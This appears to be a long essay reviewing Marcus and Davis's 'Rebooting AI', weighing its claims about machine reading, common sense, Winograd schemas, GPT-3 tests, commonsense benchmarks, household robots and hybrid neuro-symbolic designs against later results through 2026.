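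Reading ordinary journalism requires the same kind of inference. On 25 April 2017 The New York Times reported that Ella Fitzgerald would have turned 100 that day, and that a saxophonist who played with her in 1990 had compared her to a vintage bottle of wine. A reader can tell from this that she was alive in 1960 but not in 1860, and that the comparison to wine is figurative. WolframAlpha, a service that answers questions from large built-in databases, had the dates of her birth and death. But when asked whether she was alive in 1960, it answered "No", because it took the question to mean whether she is alive now.

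### What they thought was missing

Marcus and Davis blamed these failures on three things that deep learning lacked, beginning with compositionality. In the sentence "The moon is 240,000 miles from the earth", a number and a unit combine to make a length, and the length combines with the names of two bodies to make a claim about the distance between them. A reader who knows the words and how they combine can understand a sentence that nobody has written before. They argued that deep learning has no direct way of doing this, because it has many separate features but no structure that relates a whole to its parts.

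To illustrate the problem, Marcus and Davis gave Google Translate an English sentence to put into French in August 2018: "The electrician whom we called to fix the telephone works on Sundays." French uses *travaille* for a person who works and *fonctionne* for a machine that works properly. Google Translate chose *fonctionne*, which would suit the telephone, the noun right before "works", but the subject of the verb is the electrician.

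A footnote adds that Google Translate translated the sentence correctly by March 2019, but the old mistake came back when Marcus and Davis left off the full stop, put the sentence in brackets or changed "electrician" to "engineer". They predicted that such problems would probably continue as long as the basic nature of the algorithm stayed the same. They deserve credit for printing the correction along with the new failures. The new failures are better evidence than the original error, because a program that had worked out the subject of the verb would not need the full stop.

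But the basic nature of the algorithm was already changing. In August 2017 Google researchers had announced the transformer, illustrating it with the sentence "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired" and a version ending in "too wide". In French, "it" is masculine if it refers to the animal and feminine if it refers to the street. The researchers reported that the transformer translated both sentences correctly, unlike the version of Google Translate then in use. The transformer was still deep learning, trained from examples without hand-written grammar.

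The second thing computers lacked was background knowledge. Take the sentence "Elsie tried to reach her aunt on the phone, but she didn't answer." Readers understand that "she" is the aunt. Marcus and Davis traced this to knowledge of how telephone calls work (one person calls and the other may or may not answer) and to a principle associated with the philosopher H. P. Grice, that speakers try to give new information. We already know that Elsie made the call, so it would be pointless to say that she didn't answer it. They wrote that deep learning "can't even begin to tackle this sort of problem".

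Finally, they said deep learning systems did not build a cognitive model. A reader of *Farmer Boy* builds one while reading and can use it for any purpose, such as answering questions, summarizing the story or writing a parody. Google Translate could work without one because French words mostly correspond to English ones, and it had millions of translated sentences to learn from. Marcus and Davis granted that the results amazed even sceptics like them. They thought the method would not work for questions such as what would have happened if Mr. Thompson had felt the expected bulge in his pocket, which they described as "not even part of the paradigm".

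They thought symbolic AI handled structure better but had not solved the problem either, because somebody has to supply every rule. A programmer can write a template that recognizes any sentence of the form "PLACE1 is DISTANCE from PLACE2", but it will fail on "The moon orbits the earth at a distance of 240,000 miles".

### The defeat of the Winograd schemas

The Elsie sentence came from a formal test that Davis had helped to build. A Winograd schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which a small change alters what a pronoun refers to. The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", where "it" is the trophy. If "large" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such pairs in 2010 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In the book, Marcus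 and Davis described the schemas as one of the most challenging tests then available.

The pairs rule out many simple tricks. A program that always picks the most recently mentioned noun will be right about one sentence of each pair and wrong about the other, so it scores 50 per cent. Levesque also required that neither simple word associations nor basic facts about categories give away the answer. He rejected "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", for instance, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Davis wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, at a steady rate of three schemas an hour.

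For years almost nothing worked. At the only formal competition, in 2016, the best of six programs got 58 per cent on a set of 60 related pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original schemas to 2018, at 57.1 per cent. Then large language models arrived. Such a model assigns a probability to any piece of text, so a program can replace "it" with each candidate and compare

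P("… because the trophy is too large") with P("… because the suitcase is too large")

and choose the likelier version. Researchers improved on this by training the models further on similar problems. In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his colleagues reached 72.5 per cent. In November 2019, two months after *Rebooting AI* came out, another team reported 90.1 per cent. People get about 95.

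In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), Marcus, Davis and their co-authors later conceded that the challenge "has largely been overcome" and that they had misjudged what success would mean. Their first explanation is that the test had flaws. Other researchers found that simple associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 standard sentences. In one of these, a tree falls through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired, which can be solved by association because people repair roofs far more often than trees. When another group tightened the scoring and controlled for leaks from the training text, the models' results fell considerably.

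Kocijan and colleagues also admit that they were wrong to assume that a machine would have to use common sense to resolve these pronouns because people do. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had warned Davis about this in an email in February 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues accept that he was right. They advise researchers to be careful with stand-in tests, to cover more kinds of knowledge, and to expect that a test which is easy to mark may not settle much. They still deny that solving the schemas shows an ability to reason consistently well with common sense.

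That conclusion is reasonable, but it undermines part of Marcus and Davis's original argument. In the book they wrote that there is often no way to resolve an ambiguity "without actually understanding what is going on". Programs later resolved nine in ten of the ambiguities chosen to illustrate the point. Either those programs had some understanding, or resolving such ambiguities doesn't require it. Kocijan and colleagues accept the second explanation. This lets them maintain that the programs lacked understanding, but they lose the best argument that this lack would hold the programs back. The failures of 2018 are still evidence that the programs of that time didn't understand the sentences, since any program that did would have passed.

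### Machine reading in 2025 and 2026

Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test might use longer documents and let the machine answer in its own words. People now give AI assistants such tasks every day. In 2019 Marcus and Davis called the idea of asking Alexa to compare two newspapers' coverage of the president "just fantasy". Assistants will now attempt this for anyone, so it is more useful to ask how often they get it right.

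The largest study of the subject is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They graded 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 per cent. Only the BBC's portion allows a comparison over time. There, the figure had dropped from 51 to 37 per cent since the BBC's first round of research, published in February 2025.

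The 45 per cent figure in the headlines does not measure how often the assistants misread articles. The most common fault, in 31 per cent of answers, was sourcing, which included giving no source at all. Gemini had this fault in 72 per cent of its answers, which raised the average. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) also found major inaccuracies in 20 per cent of answers. Some of these were out-of-date facts, which may mean that the assistant found the wrong article rather than misread the right one. The difficulty of the question mattered a lot. Of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, 9 per cent had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48 per cent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war.

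Some of the errors resemble the book's examples. When asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a Radio France comedy segment as though it were reporting, added words to the quotation and linked to an unrelated British video. To recognize satire, a reader needs background knowledge about who is speaking and why, which the words alone may not supply. The Judas problem has not entirely gone away either. A companion guide from the EBU and BBC lists "inappropriate sensitivity to prompt wording" as a fault.

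Later checks of varying quality have found similar weaknesses. A Polish organization repeated the exercise and reported comparable results in January 2026 (Markowska, 2026, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*). Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots for the day's news every day for a month. According to Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News*, 311 of their links led to an article, and only 142 of those articles fully matched the chatbot's summary. In May 2026 the start-up Forum AI reported factual errors in nearly 36 per cent of chatbots' answers about elections. That figure calls for some caution because Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model (The Straits Times, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*).

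Chatbots did better than the search engines that Marcus and Davis had criticized. In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the error, and overall the chatbots challenged false claims more often than the search engines did (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Matching the words of a question won't reveal that its premise is false, so this is a real advance on the tools of 2018.

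For long documents, a test from early 2025 called NoLiMa comes close to what Marcus and Davis had in mind. Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in a long text, worded so that it shared almost no words with the question. The text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask who has been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3 per cent of questions correctly in short texts but 69.7 per cent at 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. Newer models handle far longer inputs. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 answered 89 per cent of questions correctly on a test the company had made itself, using collections of search results between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens long. Unlike NoLiMa, that test did not rule out matching words between the question and the relevant text.

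Some kinds of network handle negation worse than others. Marcus and Davis noticed that Siri ignored the "not" in a request for a restaurant that was not McDonald's. In 2025 Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues at MIT tested models that match pictures to captions, and found that the best model chose the correct caption only about 39 per cent of the time when the choices involved words such as "no" and "not". These models turn each caption into one vector and compare it with the vector for the picture, much as Talk to Books did with sentences. Training on captions containing negation improved the results substantially, so the problem lay at least partly in the training data. Chatbots, which process a request word by word and write a reply, rarely make Siri's mistake with a request that simple.

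### Could deep learning get there?

A current chatbot would probably answer all five questions about Almanzo correctly. That would prove little, because the passage and its questions have been in print since 2019 and may be in the training text. But people now routinely give chatbots new stories, contracts and medical notes and ask for the kind of inference that the Allen Institute's model could not make.

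Marcus and Davis thought deep learning would not reach this point because no collection of questions and answers was as large as the French and English records of the Canadian parliament, and even a huge one would cover only a tiny sample of the questions people might ask. Both claims were true, and they would have been decisive if a network could learn to answer questions only from examples of questions with answers. But language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which exists in enormous quantities. Keeping track of details such as who is holding the wallet helps a model predict how a story continues.

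Signs of this appeared before the book went to press. In February 2019 OpenAI reported that GPT-2, which it had trained only to predict the next word of web pages, scored 55 on a test of questions about short passages, without using any of the test's 127,000 training examples. People score about 89, so GPT-2 was still a poor reader. But it had learned to answer some questions from text that nobody had labelled, and Marcus and Davis did not allow for that in the chapter's argument.

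It is harder to say whether these models build anything like the cognitive model that Marcus and Davis described. A user can now ask a chatbot what would have happened if Mr. Thompson had felt a bulge in his pocket, and expect a sensible reply. But the reasoning of Kocijan and colleagues implies that the reply alone is not evidence of how the chatbot produced it.

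## What did they mean by common sense, and do machines have it now?

Marcus and Davis use "common sense" to mean the basic facts that we expect any ordinary person to know. *AI's hardest problem?*, an article adapted from the book, gives examples such as "Knives cut things" and the fact that an object doesn't disappear when someone covers it with a blanket. Readers of *Farmer Boy* use this kind of knowledge to understand that Mr. Thompson slaps his pocket to check for his wallet, and a robot would need it to clear a table. Marcus and Davis thought that giving common sense to machines was both the hardest problem in AI and the most important.

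### Time, space, causes and other people

In *How to Build Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, a New York Times article of 6 September, Marcus and Davis (2019) said that common sense depends on the basic concepts of time, space and causality. To test the concept of time, they asked Google, "Did George Washington own a computer?" None of the first ten results gave the answer, and the top link led to a story about a computerized portrait of Martha Washington. Google Talk to Books returned 20 passages, some about Washington and some about the invention of computers, with nothing to connect them.

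The missing calculation is tiny. Two things can have existed at the same time only if each began before the other ended:

start₁ ≤ end₂ and start₂ ≤ end₁

Washington lived from 1732 to 1799 and the first electronic computers date from the 1940s, so the second condition would require 1940 ≤ 1799. Programs have been able to solve inequalities like this for decades, but getting from the question to the inequality is hard because the question mentions no dates and the program has to know that nobody can own something first made after their death.

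Marcus and Davis used a cheese grater to illustrate common sense about space and causality. A young child who has never seen one can work out why the holes have sharp edges, where the cheese will fall and which part to hold. They wrote that no AI of the time could relate an object's shape to its function in this way. They also pointed out that a network can learn to tell Siamese cats from the baseball player Derek Jeter without being able to infer that a photograph of two Jeters, unlike one of two Siamese cats, is fake. There is only one Jeter, and he can't be in two places at once.

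Common sense also includes understanding other people's minds. In *The Godfather*, the film producer Woltz finds the severed head of his horse in his bed, and viewers immediately understand that the Corleone family's lawyer, Tom Hagen, is threatening him. When Marcus and Davis wrote out what the viewer understands, they had to include one character's thoughts about another's (Hagen foresaw what Woltz would realize), a purpose, and two hypotheticals (what else Hagen could arrange and what will happen if Woltz refuses).

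### Why it is hard to collect

People seldom write down what their readers already know. A robot waiter shouldn't serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, but few texts say so, and the waiter may need the fact only once. Common sense includes a vast number of such rarely needed facts. Marcus and Davis thought this explained why AI programs often learn the frequent cases quickly and then improve more and more slowly.

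Most of the facts also have exceptions. A programmer can write that birds fly unless the program has been told otherwise, and then tell it about penguins. But people also draw sensible conclusions from unreliable reports, similar cases and what somebody left out, and nobody had a general method for doing all of this. It also isn't clear how broad a rule should be. Everyone knows that sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot. A rule about pins and carrots is too narrow to be worth writing, but a rule about all sharp objects would wrongly predict that a pin leaves a hole in water.

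Finally, the different parts of common sense have to work together. Someone slicing a courgette may also be cooking dinner for four and meeting a partner's parents for the first time. If the knife slips, all three go badly, and a person sees this easily. In 2015 no program could reason well about how actions at different levels affect one another. A program with a little common sense was therefore not much more useful than one with none, which made the work hard to justify to anyone who wanted results at every stage.

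### Rules, volunteers and web pages

The largest attempt to write common sense down by hand was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat started in 1984. He planned to spend ten years encoding 400 encyclopedia articles and everything a reader would need to know to understand them, but the project went on for decades. A version that his company released in 2012 contained 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, most of which only placed things in categories. Another version, for researchers, had five million facts. Outsiders who tried to use it found more than 20,000 "microtheories", or bundles of facts for particular contexts, some of them almost empty, in a hierarchy up to 50 levels deep. Marcus and Davis's main complaint was that no one could tell how well Cyc worked, because its makers had never published a systematic evaluation.

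ConceptNet, a project at the MIT Media Lab since 1999, collected facts from volunteers instead of paying experts for them. Marcus and Davis found that the volunteers tended to offer trivia, such as that the platypus lays eggs, rather than the basic facts a computer needs, such as that dead things stay dead. Volunteers also had no reason to be as precise as a program requires. ConceptNet listed a cook as a person and also as something used to satisfy hunger, because "cook" meant a job in one entry and an activity in the other. A robot that combined the two entries might serve a person as food.

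Other projects extracted facts from web pages. NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner at Carnegie Mellon University, searched for phrases like "cities such as New York, Paris, and Berlin" and inferred that each place named was a city. By 2015 it had collected 89 million candidate facts, but it assigned high confidence to only about two million. Its database included 9,047 amphibians but no poems. It also had almost no way to represent time, so it would treat an old report about a team's quarterback as current.

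In *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, Marcus and Davis recall concluding in 2015 that no existing technique would be enough on its own. This was a fair judgement of the projects they had examined, but the next serious candidate was a language model, which nobody had designed to collect common sense.

### Testing GPT-3

In August 2020 Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 by having it continue about 80 unfinished stories. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. He ran almost all the stories at two settings. At one, GPT-3 always chose the most probable continuation, and at the other it chose with some randomness. Marcus and Davis then graded each continuation as a success, a failure or flawed. They repeated the exercise in June 2022 with a newer version of GPT-3 at a single setting.

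| Story | 2020, most probable | 2020, some randomness | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You add grape juice to cranberry juice and drink it | You are now dead (failure) | Your brother's face makes you stop (failure) | It won't taste great but will probably be fine (flawed) |
| A table is too wide for the doorway | Saw the door in half (failure) | Take the table apart (success) | Turn it sideways (success) |
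| You stir lemonade with a cigarette | The butt gets stuck in the glass (success) | It keeps falling on the floor (failure) | Ash gets into the drink (success) |
| Your mother was in Barcelona and your father in Tokyo at your birth | Born in Barcelona (success) | Born in Tokyo (failure) | Born in an airplane (failure) |
| Rain has soaked your flour | Dry it with a fan (failure) | Dry it in the sun (failure) | Buy more (success) |

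Of the 157 tests in 2020, 71 were successes, 70 were failures and 16 were flawed. Marcus and Davis presented the results in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an MIT Technology Review article that included six of the failures. In one, GPT-3 has a lawyer with a stained suit go to court in his bathing suit. They concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more".

Critics objected to how Marcus and Davis had chosen the stories. The pair had first tried their ideas on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and had dropped every story that the game continued sensibly, without keeping a count. The published results would look the same whether they had dropped 20 stories or 920. Marcus and Davis (2020) disclosed this in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, called the totals "essentially meaningless" and asked other researchers not to use the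 stories as a benchmark.

The grading was also open to question. In one story, a diner without a spoon tries to drink his soup with his eyeglasses, and GPT-3 continued it by having him borrow a neighbour's spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because people in restaurants don't do that, but the story's premise was already unrealistic. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and a story in which a thirsty man can't smell what he is about to drink usually ends badly. Its continuation of the grape juice story, "You are now dead", may therefore reflect the conventions of fiction, and doesn't prove that GPT-3 mistook grape juice for a poison.

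GPT-3 often gave a better answer when a question was reworded. When Marcus and Davis turned the juice story into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly answered that the mixture was safe. In *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a user of the forum LessWrong told GPT-3 that it was Stephen Hawking and answered questions correctly, then gave it some earlier commonsense questions. It answered them all well, and the user concluded that Marcus was wrong. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but it is little evidence that GPT-3 had learned nothing about the world, since a system without the relevant knowledge could answer correctly only by luck, whatever the wording.

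The 2022 tests were partly a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had tried six of the failed prompts on the newer GPT-3 and got four correct answers, one questionable one and one wrong one. In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) pointed out that retesting only the failures can reveal improvement but never decline. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly answered that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, seven remain, but in 2022 it answered five. On the full set of 80, Davis and Marcus counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a rise in the success rate from 45 to 50 per cent. With so few tests, a change of that size could easily be chance, though they did find the answers less bizarre and more on topic.

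One of the 2022 failures is a version of the Washington question. The prompt given to GPT-3 said that a photograph showed Gustav Klimt and Andy Warhol together, that Klimt died in 1918 and that Warhol was born in 1928. The model's output was that the photograph was taken no earlier than 1928, but no such photograph is possible because Klimt died ten years before Warhol was born. Davis ran more tests that year and described them in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically".

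After OpenAI released its video generator Sora to the public in December 2024, Marcus and Davis acknowledged that newer models no longer made GPT-3's mistakes, but they had found others. One model seemed to treat the earth as visible to an astronaut on the far side of the moon, and it confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing. Companies could fix any one example, they wrote, but new ones kept turning up. They were right, but the same would be true of a system that made mistakes a hundred times less often than GPT-3. Showing how much had changed would require measuring the error rate on a fair sample of questions.

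### The trouble with benchmarks

Davis told Communications of the ACM that he didn't think the field had very good ways of measuring common sense. His 2023 survey, *Benchmarks for Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, listed 139 tests, of which 102 used text, 18 images, 12 video and 7 simulated environments. He found that the tests were often flawed and left out many aspects of common sense, so nobody could reliably say how much of it AI systems had.

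HellaSwag, a test that Rowan Zellers and colleagues released in 2019, shows how hard it is to measure common sense in machines. A program reads the start of a description, such as a video caption, and chooses the most sensible of four endings. At first people scored about 95 per cent and the best program scored under 48. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 95.3. By then the company Surge AI had checked a sample of the questions and reported errors in 36 per cent of them, including ungrammatical text and wrong endings that made as much sense as the right one. A program can also do well on some tests by picking up patterns in how people write right and wrong answers. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) controlled for this by testing how well a language model could pick the answer without using the context. If the model scores well that way, the test is partly measuring something other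 than common sense.

More recent tests use questions that people find easy but that are meant to trick models. SimpleBench, from the maker of the YouTube channel AI Explained, has about 200 of them. A typical question gives the number of ice cubes someone puts into a frying pan each minute and asks how many whole cubes are left at the end. The answer is none, because the pan is hot. A small group of people averaged about 84 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 42 per cent in 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 76 per cent in November 2025. Gains like these are hard to explain if the models have no commonsense knowledge. The remaining errors look more like failures to use that knowledge when a question is misleading.

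Tests of social reasoning suggest the same. In 2025 Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as how somebody should handle an angry colleague. The models averaged 81 per cent and people 56. But choosing good advice from a list is easier than predicting what people will do from what they know. In a 2024 test called SimpleToM, Yuling Gu and colleagues described a shopper who picks up a closed can of crisps that have gone mouldy. GPT-4o almost always answered correctly that the shopper would not know about the mould. It was right only about half the time, though, when asked how people in such stories would behave, for example whether the shopper would pay for the can or report it. It did far better when the researchers included its own answer about what the shopper knew in the prompt.

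Models were weaker at physical reasoning from video. In June 2025 researchers at Meta released IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that passes behind a screen and never comes out. People were nearly perfect, while most models did no better than guessing. Infants a few months old look longer at impossible events of this kind, and Marcus and Davis had urged AI researchers to learn from those experiments. They were also unimpressed by Sora, whose early videos of a person blowing out a candle or tearing a sheet of paper had visible errors. A chatbot can now explain how a cheese grater works and why Washington never owned a computer, but predicting how objects will move is a separate ability that robots need more than chatbots do.

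### Rosie, the Roomba and NEO

*Rebooting AI* compares Rosie from *The Jetsons* with the best-selling robot at the time, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, which had no hands or feet. Marcus and Davis thought any intelligent creature must work out five things, from its own position to its longer-term plans, and a real Rosie would have to do this constantly. If a cat ran out while she was carrying a tray of glasses down a hall, she would have to know where she was in the hall, recognize that the cat would keep moving, decide to stop, stop without tipping the tray, and still get the glasses to the kitchen.

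Marcus and Davis thought that roboticists had done an excellent job of working out a robot's position and a fairly good job of controlling individual movements. They saw much less progress in assessing situations, predicting what would probably happen and choosing what to do as things changed. These gaps matter less in a factory, because engineers decide in advance which objects a robot will meet and keep everything else out of its way. Nobody can do that in a home, and Marcus and Davis wrote that in an open-ended world "there will never be enough data". Shortform objects that rovers already find their own way around obstacles on Mars. That is impressive, but the rocks there stay where they are, and there are no people to leave new obstacles in a rover's path.

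Robots might make up for missing data by simulating what will happen, as video games do. Marcus and Davis argued that simulation works well only when the task is prediction, the physical model is accurate, the robot has accurate information about shapes and positions, and a precise prediction is useful. A robot reaching into a full cupboard has little of that information. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence took a different approach with its model π0.5, which it trained on web pictures and text as well as about 400 hours of data from robots working in homes and similar places. The model first generates a step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements to carry it out. In homes that were not in its training data, it could put dishes in the sink and tidy a bedroom, though the company said that it often made mistakes. The model can learn from the web that plates go in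 the sink, so the robot does not have to learn this from experience.

A more neutral measure is the BEHAVIOR Challenge, a 2025 competition in which programs controlled a simulated robot through 50 household tasks. The winner scored 26 per cent, even with partial credit for unfinished tasks. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, called the present a golden age for putting robots to work, because smartphones and electric scooters had made cameras, motors and batteries cheap. But he warned that demonstration videos were not enough. Brooks has a commercial interest here, since Robust.AI, the company he founded with Marcus, now makes robotic carts for warehouses. He also expects humanoid robots to spread slowly, and notes that technologies that reshaped the world economy took more than 50 years of large-scale use to do so.

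In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid for the home that resembles Rosie and costs $20,000. Sacra's investor report *$5T/year human-shaped Roomba* says NEO takes roughly two minutes to fold a sweater. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried it that month, a 1X employee in a headset was controlling it. 1X said that customers could ask for a remote operator whenever NEO faced a chore it had not learned. The operator then supplies the judgement that Marcus and Davis had said robots lacked, about what is going on and what to do next.

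## What kind of hybrid system did they want built?

In the sixth and seventh chapters of *Rebooting AI*, Marcus and Davis describe a system in which neural networks would do much of the learning, while symbolic machinery would store precise facts and reason over them. The system would start with some knowledge of time, space and causes, and would use it to build a cognitive model of each situation. Marcus and Davis argue for each of these parts but do not offer a finished design.

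### Eleven lessons from the human mind

The sixth chapter gives AI researchers eleven lessons from psychology, linguistics and philosophy. *Insights for AI from the Human Mind* (Marcus and Davis, 2021) repeats them more briefly. Marcus and Davis warn against looking for a single principle behind intelligence, because the mind has many specialized parts and even a small task may need two mechanisms. They cite Marcus's early work with Pinker on word endings, in which the two argued that children use a rule for regular verbs (add "-ed") and a separate associative memory, much like a neural network, for irregular ones such as "sang". On this account, a child says "goed" when the memory fails to supply "went" and the rule applies instead.

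Several of the lessons concern how the mind represents the world. Marcus and Davis think that people store definite facts, which a symbolic program might write as

part-of(Berlin, Germany)
visited(Kennedy, Berlin, June 1963)

If the program also has a rule that anyone who visits a place also visits any larger place that contains it, it can conclude that Kennedy visited Germany. A neural network stores such facts only approximately, as numbers, with no single entry for Kennedy's visit. Marcus and Davis thought this explained why networks were poor at inference. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, could not reliably work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and adds another.

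Facts can also contain other facts. The statement loved(sailor, girl) can go inside imagined(Maria, loved(sailor, girl)), which can go inside a statement about an essay that Chris wrote. Because the structure is explicit, a program can infer that Maria imagined the love affair and that it may never have happened. People also keep track of particular things, such as a car with a dented boot, separately from their general knowledge of cars.

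Much of what people know is abstract, so it covers cases they have never met. In *The Next Decade in AI*, a paper published five months after the book, Marcus (2020) gave the example of a broken bottle. People expect some of the contents to escape, whatever the size of the bottle and whether it held coffee or ball bearings, but they don't expect them to end up 300 metres away. This knowledge is also causal, because it includes the fact that breaking the bottle lets the contents out. People seldom need to know the science behind such rules. For example, they take aspirin because it makes them feel better, without understanding the biochemistry. Marcus and Davis thought machines would need similar rough causal knowledge, because a detailed simulation would require too much information.

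Concepts also depend on theories. The psychologist Frank Keil asked children about a raccoon that had been surgically altered to look and smell like a skunk. The children insisted it was still a raccoon, presumably because they believed an animal's insides make it what it is. They did not reason this way about a coffeepot turned into a bird feeder. When Marcus had GPT-2 complete a sentence about a raccoon in a skunk costume, it wrote that the raccoon would be a skunk. Finally, people use what they know to interpret what they see, so they may read the same ambiguous mark as a letter in one place and a number in another.

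### Starting with time, space and causes

The eleventh lesson is that a learner should not begin as a blank slate. According to *Insights for AI from the Human Mind*, people are probably born understanding that the world contains lasting objects that move along connected paths. They also seem to start with some sense of geometry and quantity, and the basis of an intuitive psychology. On The Jim Rutt Show, Marcus explained that a baby who already expects objects to last can start learning what they do, instead of first spending a long time discovering from raw sensations that objects exist.

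Marcus and Davis wanted AI systems to start with frameworks for time, space and causality, but they did not want programmers to build in everything. Marcus wrote that people learn most of what they know, including that lighters are better than cotton balls for starting fires, and that new inventions would soon make any fixed stock of knowledge out of date. The built-in frameworks would make learning easier by ruling out most wrong explanations in advance.

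Marcus's best evidence from AI for built-in structure was convolution, which shares weights across a picture. In 1989 LeCun showed that a network recognized handwritten digits more accurately when he built this structure in. In a public debate in December 2019, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the University of Montreal, told Marcus that convolution was acceptable because it took only "three lines of code", but he was wary of building in much more. Marcus replied that evolution had built much more into the brain. More than 90 per cent of the human genome is active in brain development, and a modern computer has room for far more built-in knowledge than a genome.

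This is a good argument that a learner can start with a lot of structure, but a weaker one that engineers should supply it. The brain's structure evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and nobody knows how to write the equivalent in code. Convolution is also a very general assumption about pictures, whereas a framework for causality would need much more specific knowledge. A network might instead learn such a framework from a very large amount of data, which would take the place of evolution.

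### Variables, bindings and records

Conventional programs can store a rule about all bottles, including bottles they have never seen, by using what Marcus lists as four basic ideas: variables, instances, bindings and operations. In the formula y = x + 2, x is a variable, and the number 3 is an instance, or a particular value that x might have. A program binds x to 3, which means that x stands for 3 for the time being, and the operation of addition then gives 5. To apply the grandparent rule, a program similarly binds X to Ruth, Y to Daniel and Z to Mia.

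A program that binds x to its input and returns x will copy an odd number correctly the first time it receives one, unlike Marcus's small networks of the 1990s. The program's rule holds for every value because the programmer defined it without using examples.

The same machinery lets a program keep a record of an individual and update it. Marcus gave GPT-2 a story in which someone leaves clothes at the dry cleaner's and has yet to pick them up, then asked where the clothes were. GPT-2 answered "at my mom's house". A program with a record for the clothes would list their location as the dry cleaner's until some event changed it. Google's chatbot Meena, announced in early 2020, named Avenged Sevenfold as its favourite band and then, when asked, as its least favourite. Marcus blamed the lack of a lasting record of Meena's preferences.

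Marcus wrote that transformers such as GPT-2 and Meena had workarounds for variables and records, but that these would probably fail unless engineers supplemented them. Chatbots now seldom contradict themselves within two questions, so the workarounds have proved better than he expected, at least in short conversations.

### A restaurant that is not McDonald's

Marcus and Davis wanted the symbolic part to handle requests like one for fast food that was "not McDonald's", which Siri answered with a list of three McDonald's restaurants. *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can't Read?* explains why statistics about words are little help here. The words "king" and "queen" often occur in similar contexts, but nothing connects Wendy's with the word "not", and people seldom describe a Burger King as "not McDonald's".

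A conventional program can answer the request with two lists. If F is the list of nearby fast-food restaurants and M is the list of McDonald's branches, the answer is

F − M = {x in F : x is not in M}

Here x is a variable that the program binds to each restaurant in turn. If F contains two McDonald's branches, a Burger King and a Wendy's, the program finds both McDonald's branches in M and drops them, leaving the Burger King and the Wendy's. It would work just as well for a restaurant that opened yesterday, as long as someone had added it to the list. Marcus and Davis complained that lists, which programmers have used for more than fifty years, were "not even part of the fabric of deep learning".

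Subtracting one list from another is easy, but the system first has to turn speech into words, work out that "not" applies to McDonald's and not to fast food, and find the right lists. It also needs to know which restaurants count as fast food, and the category is unclear. Marcus and Davis's own example of a good answer includes an IHOP, which is a pancake chain with table service. People phrase such requests in endless ways, and nobody could write a rule for each one. A network that has learned from many examples is much better suited to this part of the job, so the query supports using a hybrid rather than symbols alone.

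### The lost wallet as a cognitive model

Marcus and Davis describe the cognitive model of the *Farmer Boy* story in ordinary prose. We can write out a small version to see how a program could use one. It has two people, Almanzo and Mr. Thompson, and three things: the wallet W, the money M inside it, and Mr. Thompson's pocket P. Mr. Thompson owns W and M. The model lists the events in chronological order and records what each person believes after each one.

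| Time | Event | Mr. Thompson's belief | Almanzo's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W falls into the street | W is in P | None about W |
| 2 | Almanzo finds W | W is in P | Somebody has lost W |
| 3 | Almanzo asks Mr. Thompson if he has lost a wallet | W may not be in P | W may be Mr. Thompson's |
| 4 | Mr. Thompson slaps P and feels no wallet | He has lost W | W may be Mr. Thompson's |
| 5 | Almanzo shows him W, and he says it is his | Almanzo found W | W is Mr. Thompson's |
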